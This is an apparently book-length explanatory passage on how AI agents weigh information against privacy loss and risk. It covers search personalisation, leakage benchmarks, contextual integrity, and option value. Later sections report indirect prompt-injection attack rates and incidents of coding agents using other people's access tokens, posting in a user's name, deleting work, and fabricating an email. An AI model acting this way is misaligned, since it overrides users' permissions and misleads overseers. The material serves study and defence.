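With 31 facts to choose from, there are more than two billion possible sets. Krause and Horvitz prove that no fast method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best score, unless NP-hard problems turn out to have fast solutions. They use a local search method by Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák:

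1. Start with the single fact that has the highest score.
2. Add a fact if this clearly raises the score, and repeat until no addition does.
3. Remove a fact if this clearly raises the score, then go back to step 2.
4. When no change helps, compare the chosen set with the set of all the facts left out, and return the better one.

If no set has a negative score, the method is guaranteed to reach at least a third of the best possible score, minus a small allowance. The last step looks odd, but the proof of this guarantee depends on it.

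### How survey answers set the price

Krause and Horvitz tested the method on 247,684 searches made between December 2005 and January 2007 by 9,523 people who had volunteered to share their data with Microsoft. Most of the 31 facts were yes-or-no, such as whether the user had made the same search before or had ever visited a page about sports.

To set λ, Krause and Horvitz surveyed people through Microsoft's internal channels and received 1,451 replies. They asked how sensitive respondents would be about sharing their location at different levels of detail, from region down to street address, and how much search would have to improve before respondents would share information of a given sensitivity. Krause and Horvitz counted a doubling of search performance as one bit and a fourfold improvement as two.

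These answers give how many bits people would want in return for sharing, say, their city. The search data show how much knowing the city raises the chance of identification. If people wanted 1 bit and the chance rose by 0.2, λ would be 1 / 0.2 = 5. Fitting all the levels of detail together gave a λ of about 5.12. With that λ, people would accept a 0.1 rise in the chance of identification if search became about 43% faster.

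The respondents may have trusted search engines more than most people do, since Microsoft ran one. They were also judging an unusually safe exchange, because they were told the engine would use the information for one query and then discard it.

### Most of the benefit from seven facts

When Krause and Horvitz ignored privacy and added the most useful facts first, the benefit levelled off at about 1.92 bits after 14 facts. They then varied λ and plotted the benefit against the privacy loss. The curve bends sharply where λ is between 1 and 10. Near the bend, the engine gets nearly all the benefit with close to the lowest privacy loss, and collecting more facts adds little benefit but loses a lot of privacy. The survey's value of λ falls within this range, so a rough estimate may be good enough.

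At a λ of 5.12, the method chose seven facts about the user and the search: the user's age group, the ending of their internet domain, whether it was a workday, whether they searched daily, whether they had made this search before, whether they had visited this site before, and whether they had visited sports pages. The method first chose occupation, the most useful single fact, but later removed it because people considered it sensitive and the other facts made it less useful.

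| Facts collected | Benefit (bits) | Score after privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| The seven chosen facts | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| General search statistics | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| All demographic facts | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| All topic interests | below 1.4 | −1.73 |

The seven facts provide almost three-quarters of the maximum benefit. Topic interests score badly because a full list of the subjects someone reads about is often enough to single them out.

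Because that score is negative, the guarantee of one third also doesn't strictly apply. The usual fix is to add a constant to every score so that none is negative. If the best score is 0.83 and the constant is 1.73, the best score becomes 2.56, and the guarantee is only a third of that, or 0.85. Subtracting the constant again gives −0.88, which is worse than collecting nothing. The reason to use the method is therefore how well it did in this test.

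Four of the seven facts also require a record of the user's past searches or visits. The survey respondents were more sensitive about the engine storing just the topics of pages they had visited than about sharing their city or birth year. An estimate of the privacy loss that assumes the engine discards the data immediately is probably too low for those four facts, unless the record stays on the user's own device.

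Krause and Horvitz considered collecting different facts for different queries, which would reveal fewer facts each time. But they warned that somebody could combine the facts from separate queries.

### Company secrets in web searches

An agent that searches the web can give away pieces of private information in its queries. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with research agents that use both a company's private documents and the public web.

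Each of their 1,001 tasks is a chain of two to seven questions, in which the answer to one is needed for another. Most chains mix questions about an invented company's documents with questions about public web pages. For example, according to one document, online traffic at a company called Lee's Market grew 15% in 2020. The next question might be in which year Instagram's share of some content was 15%.

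An observer, such as the search provider, sees all the agent's web queries in order but not the documents or the agent's reasoning and answers. Suppose the agent searches twice for Lee's Market's traffic growth in 2020 and then searches for something involving 15%. No query states that traffic grew 15%, but the observer can guess it, because the agent seems to have found the figure and started using it. Gurung and colleagues call this the mosaic effect.

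They measure three levels of leakage:

| Level | What the observer can do |
|---|---|
| Intent | Work out which questions the agent is researching |
| Answer | Answer a question about the private documents when given the question |
| Full information | State a true private fact without being given a question |

On the main measure, a task counts as a leak if the observer gets at least one answer or private fact fully or partly right. A language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, played the observer, and separate calls to the same model judged its guesses.

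The table shows results for six models on 344 test tasks, with and without a prompt that warned the agent about leaks. A model solves a task only if it answers every question in the chain correctly.

| Model | Solved | Leaked | Solved with warning | Leaked with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 34.0% | 44.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 50.1% | 27.2% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 51.6% | 39.9% |
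| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 34.8% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 63.6% | 9.7% | 60.8% | 1.9% |

Gemma solved the most tasks and leaked the least, so agents evidently don't have to leak to do well. The warning reduced Gemma's leakage by four-fifths but had no effect on StepFun's. Where the warning helped, it seems to have worked mainly by making the model search the web less often, and the wording of the queries changed little.

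These rates are probably higher than a company would see in ordinary use. Gurung and colleagues describe their setup as a stress test. They rejected candidate questions that an agent could easily research without putting the private answer in a query, and their observer sees every query from one task, with no other users' queries mixed in.

Agents also overshare on everyday tasks. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested agents on 20 such tasks, including checking the weather near a doctor's office. GPT-4o with a privacy prompt did best, but more than a third of its tool calls still contained personal data that the task didn't need.

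### Profiles from ordinary tool calls

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, tested what an observer could learn about a person from an agent's tool calls. They invented 1,000 users and had an agent carry out four tasks for each, one each in travel, health, shopping and careers. Language models then guessed 17 attributes of each user. They were right 17.97% of the time without seeing any calls, 26.25% with the calls from one task, and 32.77% with the calls from all four linked together.

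The calls from one task raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and the other three tasks together added only 6.5. Each additional task can therefore add less to an observer's ability to guess attributes such as religion or health, even though the chance of singling out one person rises faster and faster. Only 35 of the observers' 16,000 guesses at highly specific identifiers were correct.

### Training for success increases leakage

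Gurung and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. One earned rewards only for progress on the task, such as finding the document with the answer. The other, which they call Privacy-Aware Deep Research, also lost reward for leaking private information.

| Training | Solved | Leaked | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Task rewards only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
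| Task rewards and privacy penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

When trained only on task rewards, the model learned to search more, and each query revealed more to the observer. The reward included no penalty for losing privacy, so training did not discourage these disclosures.

The model trained with the penalty also searched more often than the untrained one, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3%, down from 17.3%. In one task, the agent had to find which security firm had flagged about 20% of newly observed web domains as malicious. The untrained model put the 20% in its query. The trained model searched for firms that monitor new domains and flag malicious ones, and still found the right page. But it had named the company in an earlier query, and the observer recovered part of a private fact.

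The penalty came from a small classifier trained on StepFun's judgements, so the model may have learned to hide facts from StepFun in particular, and a better observer could recover more. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the observer and judge on 100 test tasks, it found leaks in 52.0% for the untrained model, 75.7% after task-only training and 14.3% after privacy training. It could also work out what the privacy-trained agent was researching in about three-quarters of the tasks, which might be the most damaging leak for a company preparing a secret takeover.

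### Which query is to blame

At each planning step, the agent sends a batch of one or more web queries. A single penalty at the end of the task would not show which batch had caused the leak. The classifier therefore estimates P, the probability that a given list of queries leaks something, and the training gives each batch two scores:

Direct = max(0, P(this batch) − 0.5)

Mosaic = max(0, P(recent queries with this batch) − max(P(recent queries without it), 0.5))

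The penalty is the larger of the direct score and the mosaic score. Suppose P is 0.2 for the new batch alone and 0.3 for the earlier queries, but 0.9 for all of them together. The direct score is 0 and the mosaic score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4. If P were already 0.85 for the earlier queries, the penalty for the same batch would be only 0.05, because the observer could probably have guessed the secret without it.

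Like Krause and Horvitz's formula, this penalises each piece of information for what it adds to everything the observer already has. Both scores help reduce leaks, since the model leaked on 15.1% of tasks when Gurung and colleagues used only the direct score, and on 14.5% when they penalised only leaks from combining batches.

The method attributes a leak to the batch that completes it, even if an earlier batch supplied half of the information. It also goes back only as far as the previous question in the chain, so the mosaic score misses secrets that the agent gives away in pieces more than one question apart.

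The reward penalises leaking but can still favour it. A batch earns 1.25 if it finds the document the agent needs, and 0.25 if it searches the right kind of source without finding it. The penalty for leaking can't exceed 0.5, so when only a leaking query will find the document, that query earns at least 0.75, while a safe but unsuccessful search earns 0.25. The penalty also ignores how sensitive each private fact is, so a customer satisfaction score counts the same as an unannounced deadline.

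### Privacy as a rule about proper flows

Some philosophers and lawyers think that a price is the wrong way to describe privacy. The main alternative is contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls the de facto standard framework for reasoning about privacy expectations in language models. As Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets it out, privacy means that personal information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting. A norm has to specify five things:

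| Part of the norm | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | A patient |
| Sender | The patient |
| Recipient | A doctor |
| Type of information | Symptoms |
| Condition on passing it on | In confidence |

When a patient describes symptoms to a doctor, the patient loses no privacy, so there is no loss to subtract from the benefit. If the doctor passes the same information to the patient's employer, that breaks the norm for sharing it. Nissenbaum therefore objects to the phrase "trade privacy for utility", which treats privacy as secrecy. Krause and Horvitz's formula subtracts a penalty for any fact that makes a person easier to identify, whoever receives it, and allows any disclosure if the benefit is large enough.

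People's judgements support part of this view. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) had 569 people rate short descriptions of data use that varied the recipient and the purpose. Both strongly affected how acceptable people found the use of sensitive information. A fixed sensitivity score for each fact leaves out both. Krause and Horvitz did specify them in their survey, but the value they put on privacy therefore applies only to that exchange.

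### The case for a price

A norm can permit two flows of information without showing which is better. Suppose an assistant may properly send a pharmacy the information it needs to check for drug interactions. The assistant still has to decide whether to send one prescription, the full list or the whole medical record. Each addition makes the check a little more reliable but exposes a little more private information. The assistant can decide where to stop by putting a value on the privacy lost and comparing it with the gain in reliability. Similarly, a norm that let a search engine collect any of the 31 facts would not have shown which seven provide most of the benefit.

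Any strict rule also involves a trade-off, which putting a number on the privacy loss makes explicit. Forbidding a disclosure whatever the benefit means treating the loss as infinite, but people often disclose things willingly when it helps them. For each fact in Krause and Horvitz's survey, more than half the respondents would have shared it to double search performance.

The right value of λ is hard to find. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2010) found that people put markedly different values on their data depending on whether they were accepting money to disclose it or paying to protect it. The order in which people considered the offers also mattered. If the same person has several prices for the same fact, we can't simply read the correct λ off a survey.

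Acquisti (2024), in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, argues that nobody knows how to add up the possible harms of disclosing personal information in one unit. These harms range from wasted time and higher prices to discrimination, stigma and, rarely, physical violence. Each may be unlikely for any one disclosure, but there are so many that the total could be large. Acquisti, an economist, considers economic arguments useful alongside others, but objects to letting them crowd out concerns such as dignity and autonomy, which are hard to quantify.

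### The case for norms

A query often exposes someone other than the person who benefits from it. If a user has an agent research a friend's illness, the friend loses privacy so that the user can get an answer. How much the user values privacy is no guide to what the friend would accept. A norm that covers the person the information is about, as well as the person sending it, at least takes the friend into account.

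Norms can also protect a practice that no single disclosure would destroy. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear their medical information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which puts other people's health at risk too. If every agent weighed only its own disclosure, each would find almost no effect on trust in medicine, even though the disclosures together could damage it.

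Users also can't be expected to judge the privacy loss correctly when they disclose information. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that people can't understand all the relevant facts when they agree to share data with a website, and that clearer privacy policies won't solve this. She proposes rules for each setting about what websites may collect and whom they may share it with.

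But new technologies often have no settled norms. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis explains that followers of the theory then look for a similar older setting, such as a public library for a search engine, and treat a flow of information as suspect if it would break that setting's norms. They may still approve the flow if it serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral values. Diamantis argues that both steps leave so much room for judgement that well-funded companies could usually justify the flows they wanted in court.

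A second difficulty is that pieces of information can reveal more together than separately. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest mentions at a party that his first confessor admitted to a murder. A guest then greets the priest and says he was the first person to confess to him. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer. Nissenbaum accepts that norms for simple data may not be enough to govern what people infer from it, and that raw data such as mouse clicks can fall outside the norms entirely. An agent's web queries create the same problem, since each can look proper while the set reveals a secret. The mosaic penalty measures this combined disclosure, which norms for single flows of information don't cover.

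### Rules and prices together

Nissenbaum's theory also involves weighing interests. Deciding whether an established norm or a new practice is better means comparing who gains and who loses, and considering moral values and the purposes of the setting. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people should do this weighing when they set or revise a rule, as in contextual integrity, or whether the agent should weigh privacy loss against the value of information at every query.

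Current agents are not very reliable at this. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models tasks that required only a narrow request for data. The models fetched sensitive information beyond what the task required in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases, and the models that completed more tasks tended to fetch more. In one example, a task needed a single vital sign, and the agent also retrieved the patient's national ID and home address. Asking a model to apply norms also has problems. *PrivacyFlow* reports that models' judgements diverge from people's as situations become more detailed, and that they shift with the way a scenario is presented.

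A program outside the model can enforce some rules instead. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) limits which documents reach the model, on the grounds that this is more reliable than constraining what the model does with them. The research agents in *MosaicLeaks* needed the company's documents to do their work, so Gurung and colleagues filtered the outgoing queries. Their filter removed the company's name and any other names, dates or amounts it had detected in the documents the agent had seen.

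| Training | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% solved, 34.0% leaked | 48.8% solved, 11.6% leaked |
| Task rewards only | 59.3% solved, 51.8% leaked | 57.1% solved, 17.1% leaked |
| Task rewards and privacy penalty | 58.1% solved, 6.5% leaked | 57.5% solved, 2.0% leaked |

The filter alone removed about two-thirds of the untrained model's leaks without reducing the number of tasks it solved. The penalty removed more, and using both worked best. The filter catches names and figures that the model fails to leave out, while the penalty teaches the model to avoid revealing combinations of details that a filter can't recognise.

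In the model trained with the penalty, a stricter filter that removed every name, date and amount, private or not, lowered leakage from 2.0% to 1.1%. It also lowered the share of tasks solved from 57.5% to 52.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a leak would be. Krause and Horvitz's method also allows a fixed limit, such as never collecting facts that are true of fewer than 100 people, instead of weighing privacy loss against usefulness. Such a limit may suit harms that are rare but very serious.

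## When gathering information can cause harm

Besides leaking information during a search, an agent can break a working system by testing it, open a record it has no permission to read, or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Good's theorem, that free information never hurts on average, doesn't rule out any of these harms, and the reason is different for each.

### Three assumptions that fail

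A test on a live system can change the thing it measures. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, describes someone who may bet tomorrow that a car has more than ten gallons of fuel. Starting the engine to read the gauge burns some of the fuel and makes the bet worse. Pruss argues that Good's theorem extends to experiments under three conditions: running the experiment without learning the result doesn't change the value of any option, learning the result doesn't change those values given what the result is, and learning the result doesn't affect what it is. A trial payment on a shop's live system breaks the first condition, because it may charge a real customer even if nobody looks at the result.

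Opening a private record breaks the second condition because the person it describes is worse off once the agent has read it, even though the contents stay the same. For Ahmed and Salow, a cost is whatever the agent considers one, so an agent that gives no weight to permission will see no cost in opening the record. Its utilities are mistaken, even though it calculates correctly from them.

A hostile page can cause harm through instructions planted in it, even if reading the page changes nothing in the world. An ideal agent would treat a planted instruction only as evidence that somebody wrote it there, and would trust the page less. But a language model receives the page and the user's request as one stream of text, so it may carry out the planted instruction. This breaks the assumption that the agent responds soundly to what it learns.

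Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* reports a defence that treats such harms as hidden costs of learning. This defence works only if the agent can estimate the harms well enough.

### The break-even chance of an accident

The supplier test from the first section was worth 20.1. Suppose it costs 5 to run and has a small chance, p, of causing an accident with a loss of 1,000. Then

Net value = 20.1 − 5 − p × 1,000

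The net value is 5.1 if p is 1% and −4.9 if p is 2%. It reaches zero when p is 15.1 / 1,000, or 1.51%, so the agent should run the test only if p is below that.

An agent needs many runs to learn from experience whether its accident rate is 1% or 2%. In 1,600 runs, it should expect about 16 accidents at the lower rate and 32 at the higher one. If it concludes that the rate is 2% when it sees 23 or more accidents, it will be wrong roughly 5% of the time, whichever rate is true. An agent that reviews the count after every run and stops once the evidence is clear needs about 700 to 850 runs on average, and it will have caused several accidents by then.

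A short record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. A hundred safe runs in a row happen 37% of the time if the accident rate is 1% per run, and 13% of the time if it is 2%. Larger losses make safety harder to establish because the break-even accident rate is lower. For a loss of 10,000, the break-even rate is 0.151%, and distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 16,000 runs.

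### Fixed limits and their price

One response is to stop estimating and set a fixed limit, such as never running a test on a system that customers are using. For a single order, the difficulty of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate is a weak reason to do this. An agent that thinks the two rates equally likely can use 1.5%, which gives a net value of 0.1. Whichever way it decides, it loses only about 5 on average if it is wrong.

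The argument is stronger when errors can be large or can repeat. If the true rate is 10%, each run loses 84.9 on average. If 100,000 copies of an agent each run the test once, believing the rate is 1% when it is 2%, they lose 490,000 in total. An agent that runs whichever tests look best will also pick many whose risk it has underestimated, so its errors tend to be in one direction. An agent can follow a limit on a type of action without estimating the risk, and a person can check from a log whether it did.

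The objection to a fixed limit, as to strict privacy rules, is that no benefit can ever justify exceeding it. If the order were a thousand times larger, the test would be worth 20,100, but the limit would still forbid it, even if the chance of an accident were one in a million. Forbidding a check can also increase the total risk. A company that never tests whether it can restore its backups avoids the small risk of the test, but may discover during an emergency that the backups don't work.

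Constrained optimization is a middle way. The agent chooses the set of observations with the highest total value after ordinary costs, but only among sets whose combined chance of serious harm is below a limit. Suppose it can choose from three checks whose values simply add up:

| Check | Value after ordinary costs | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier test | 15.1 | 1% |
| Smaller test | 9 | 0.2% |
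| Reading public documents | 4 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.5%, the agent runs the smaller test and reads the documents, for a total of 13. It can't get around the limit by splitting a risky plan into small steps, because the limit applies to all the steps combined.

The limit still implies a trade-off between gain and harm. Adding the supplier test would gain 15.1 and raise the chance of harm by one percentage point. If the harm is a loss of 1,000, that increase adds an expected loss of 10, so the limit is too strict. If the harm is a loss of 5,000, it adds an expected loss of 50, so the limit correctly excludes the test. Whoever sets the limit has to make this comparison, but can do it in advance, with more time and better records than the agent has during a task.

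A limit on the probability of harm also relies on the agent's estimates of risk, so it doesn't solve the original problem by itself. It is more practical to forbid certain actions outright, such as using another person's password, and let the agent weigh value against cost for the rest.

### When the damage is permanent

If harm is irreversible, a positive net value today is not enough to justify going ahead, because waiting may be better. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that would permanently destroy a natural area. Preserving the area leaves open the choice to develop it later, when people may know more about what it is worth. Preservation therefore has an extra value that a comparison of today's estimates leaves out, even for someone who is neutral about risk.

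Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Suppose the test in the supplier example has a 1% chance of causing an accident. An engineer can say for certain tomorrow whether it would, and waiting until then costs 3.

| Plan | Net value |
|---|---|
| Test today | 5.1 |
| Wait, then test without asking | 2.1 |
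| Wait, ask, and test only if it is safe | 11.9 |

The last figure is 0.99 × 15.1 − 3. Testing today has a positive net value, but the agent should wait.

The quasi-option value is the difference between the two plans that involve waiting, about 9.8. The advantage of waiting over testing today is smaller, about 6.8, because delay itself loses some value. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) also distinguishes the value of learning if the agent waits, which is the first figure, from the net value of waiting, which is the second and corresponds to Dixit and Pindyck's measure of option value. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the whole decision, and is never less than it. Here the engineer's answer is worth about 6.8 in the whole decision, because without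 it the agent would test today.

Waiting has no advantage if no new information will arrive or if the delay loses too much value. In this example, waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than about 9.8.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

The risk from a hostile page has attracted much more measurement than most rare harms. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection: somebody plants instructions in material that an agent will read while working for someone else. The expected damage from reading a page is

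share of pages that are hostile × chance that the attack works × loss if it does

If one page in 1,000 contains a malicious instruction, these attacks succeed 2% of the time, and each success does 1,000 units of damage, then the expected damage from reading a page is 0.02 units. If an attacker knows which page the agent will read and plants an instruction there, the expected damage rises to 20 units. The success rates measured in experiments vary enormously.

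*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and met conditions for concealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. Robustness depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability.

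*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that a program revised after each failure, for up to 64 attempts. The table shows the percentage of 1,024 tasks on which an attack succeeded, for four of the seven models. The last two columns split the revised attacks by aim.

| Model | Fixed attack | Revised attack | Revised, to change the answer | Revised, to change something in the application |
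|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 31 | 41 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 81 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 79 | 86 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 93 | 97 | 84 |

GPT-5.5 looks the safest of the four models on fixed attacks and Sonnet 5 the second worst, but Sonnet 5 is clearly the safest against an attacker who keeps trying. An agent that estimated its risk from fixed attacks would misjudge both the size of the risk and which model to use. The figures for the persistent attacker each allow up to 64 attempts, so they don't give the chance of harm from one page.

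Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much harder to trick into changing something than into giving a wrong answer. This may be because they are sensibly more careful when an action has consequences, or because changing something takes more steps, which gives the attack more chances to fail. A wrong answer can be just as harmful if the user acts on it.

How often attacks on an agent succeed depends on the setting as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the company's tests of the model in different settings. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, attacks on the model as it browsed the web succeeded in 0.29% of attempts, and at least once in ten attempts in 2.06% of 389 scenarios. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, and within 200 attempts for 78.6% of the attacker's goals. Safeguards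 lowered the 78.6% only to 57.1%. Anthropic notes that this attacker was unusually strong and the scenarios simplified, so real rates would probably be lower.

No attack succeeded in coding tasks, but the test seems to have had only about 40 goals, since the other models' scores after 200 attempts are all multiples of 2.5%. A persistent attacker who could achieve 7% of such goals would still fail at all 40 about one time in twenty, so a score of zero isn't enough to show that the rate is below 1.51%.

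Newer models have become better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a test by the security company Gray Swan, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, notes a further improvement.

A page can do damage even if the agent doesn't obey it. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted better than most, with attacks succeeding in 8.4% of runs, but its success rate on the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. Successful attacks can explain at most 8.4 points of that 22.4-point fall, so at least 14 points must come from runs where the attack failed but the agent still didn't finish the task.

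When an attack through a web page works, the agent may never have weighed the risk, because it took the page's text as an instruction instead of treating it as evidence. Better estimates of the risk of reading a page don't solve this problem. A limit outside the model can reduce the loss, for example by requiring the user to approve payments after the agent has read an unfamiliar page.

### Coding agents that used access they found

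A coding agent can also cause harm when no attacker is involved. During internal use of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic staff asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but it wasn't logged in. It searched the internal system and found an access token (a string that works like a password). It was aware that the token belonged to somebody else, but used it instead of asking the user to log in.

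In a second case, the model needed information from the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for searching it. It found a token for the messaging service Slack on the computer it was using, and used the token to post a question from its user's account to an automated assistant in a public channel. Staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, but it still spoke publicly in the user's name to get information.

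In both cases the agent could have asked the user, so using the token should be compared with asking as well as with giving up. Suppose access is worth 50 to the task and the delay from asking reduces that by 2. Using the token then gains 50 compared with giving up but only 2 compared with asking, and a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000 cancels that gain of 2. The user might refuse, but an agent can't count getting around a refusal as a benefit to the user. Whatever the model's reasoning was, its choices fit an agent that gives great weight to finishing the task and very little to permission.

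Anthropic ran an automated monitor on about 10% of the model's actions in internal coding work and occasionally found more incidents of this kind. Other staff reports describe permanent damage. The model once destroyed a user's existing code changes, and another time it stopped all of a user's running programs because it thought one was broken. Yet in a separate test of over a hundred coding scenarios, it was more careful about destructive actions than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so caution about deleting things evidently doesn't guarantee caution about using other people's access.

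The same readiness to use whatever is at hand can be harmless. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking a later model, Claude Fable 5, to find out why a scrollbar had appeared in his program. He came back to find it opening windows in two of his browsers to examine the fault, although he hadn't told it to use a browser. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes much more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic found some improvement on ordinary tasks, where Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on a measure of risky behaviour that the model starts by itself.

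*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked systematically for overstepping. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls its permissions. The study's 210 tasks are ordinary requests in areas such as finance and health care, and they include files and records that look relevant but are off limits. Hidden logs record what the agents open. In the table, a higher access score means the agents kept more closely to the records they were allowed to use.

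| Model and harness | Task completion | Access score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.76 | 0.14 |

The score weights violations by their severity, so 0.14 doesn't mean that 86% of the agents' accesses were unauthorized. In general, systems that completed more of the work adhered less closely to their permissions, partly because violations increased with the number of actions, and GPT-5.4 took many more actions in Codex than in OpenClaw. The agents usually picked a reasonable tool but used it on the wrong record. Teams did worse than single agents, with an access score of 0.63 compared with 0.85 in a separate comparison.

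Telling a model to respect its limits helps only in some settings. Anthropic found that instructions reduced some of Opus 4.6's overreach in coding, and changed its coding product accordingly. When the model operated a computer through its screen, it kept working around obstacles even when its instructions discouraged this. In one test, when asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it. A limit that the computer enforces depends less on the model's judgement. If the account in the Slack case had given the model only the access its task required, the model would not have found the token, though the user would have had to answer more requests for access.

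## Training search agents with a price on each call

Search-R1 trains a language model to use a search engine by rewarding it only for correct answers. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*. On simple factual questions, the model averaged 3.3 searches out of a maximum of four and got 44.9% right. When they trained the same starting model with a reward that also penalized searching, it averaged 1.04 searches and got 44.6% right, so the extra searches had barely improved accuracy.

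If training rewards only correct answers, it favours searching even when it raises the chance of being right only from 70% to 70.1%. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each search can discourage such searches, but the model may learn a cruder habit instead of weighing each search's benefit against the penalty.

### Subtracting a price or applying a discount

The simplest charge is a fixed amount per search. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, use the reward

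score of the answer − δ × number of searches

where δ is the price of a search. If a right answer earns 1 and δ is 0.1, searching pays only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 0.1. A model with a 50% chance unaided and a 58% chance after a search should answer at once, because 0.58 − 0.1 is only 0.48.

Calibrate-Then-Act instead multiplies the reward by a discount, so each search takes away a share of the likely reward. If that share is 10%, the same search is worth making, because 0.9 × 0.58 is 0.522.

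| Chance unaided | Chance after a search | Expected reward, subtracting 0.1 | Expected reward, multiplying by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | −0.05 (don't search) | 0.045 (search) |
| 50% | 58% | 0.48 (don't search) | 0.522 (search) |
| 80% | 95% | 0.85 (search) | 0.855 (search) |

Subtracting a cost for each search from the reward makes sense when the search engine charges per query. If the problem is that delay makes the answer less useful, it makes more sense to discount the reward. But discounting gives an agent no incentive to give up on a hopeless question, because a wrong answer gets zero reward whether it comes after ten searches or none.

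Wang and colleagues still chose to multiply. When they instead added a bonus for making few calls, the model raised its reward by calling less without getting the answer right. Adding this bonus is equivalent to subtracting a price on each call, so the incentive is sound for a model that already searches well. It probably fails because a model doesn't search well at the start of training.

### Three failures to expect

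A model penalized for each search may stop searching altogether. Suppose that early in training it uses search results so badly that a search raises its chance of being right only from 20% to 25%. With a penalty of 0.1 per search, training pushes it to search less. It then gets less practice at using results, and may never learn to use them well enough for a search to raise that chance to 60%. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can have this effect.

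A model may also learn to search on every question or on none. Suppose that on half the questions, it is right 90% of the time with or without a search. On the other half, a search raises its accuracy from 10% to 70%. The average rewards are as follows:

| Habit | Price of 0.1 | Price of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always search | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Search only when necessary | 0.75 | 0.65 |

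At the lower price, always searching earns almost as much reward as searching selectively and is much easier to learn. A higher price gives selective searching a larger advantage and makes always searching no better than never searching. But if the real price is still 0.1, training at the higher price will teach the model to skip some searches that are worth making.

Finally, a model can keep acting on the price it was trained with after the real price changes. A model trained at 0.1 will skip a search that raises its chance of success by 0.06, even after the price falls to 0.02. If the price rises to 0.3, it will still make searches that raise its chance by only 0.15. To respond to a new price, the model needs that price in its input. Even that may not be enough, since the coding agent in Calibrate-Then-Act had the prices in its prompt and still learned to test first at every price unless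 it also received the odds.

### Right answers with few calls

Wang and colleagues call their method OTC, short for Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer earns a factor that depends on the number of calls, m. They built two versions. The simpler one uses a training algorithm called PPO and the factor

cos(mπ / (2m + c))

where c is the limit on calls. With a limit of four, a right answer earns 1 without a search, 0.87 after one, 0.71 after two and 0.5 after four.

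The other version uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. It records n, the smallest number of calls that has yet produced the right answer to that question. If n is zero, the factor is the same as before. Otherwise it simplifies to

sin(πm / (m + n))

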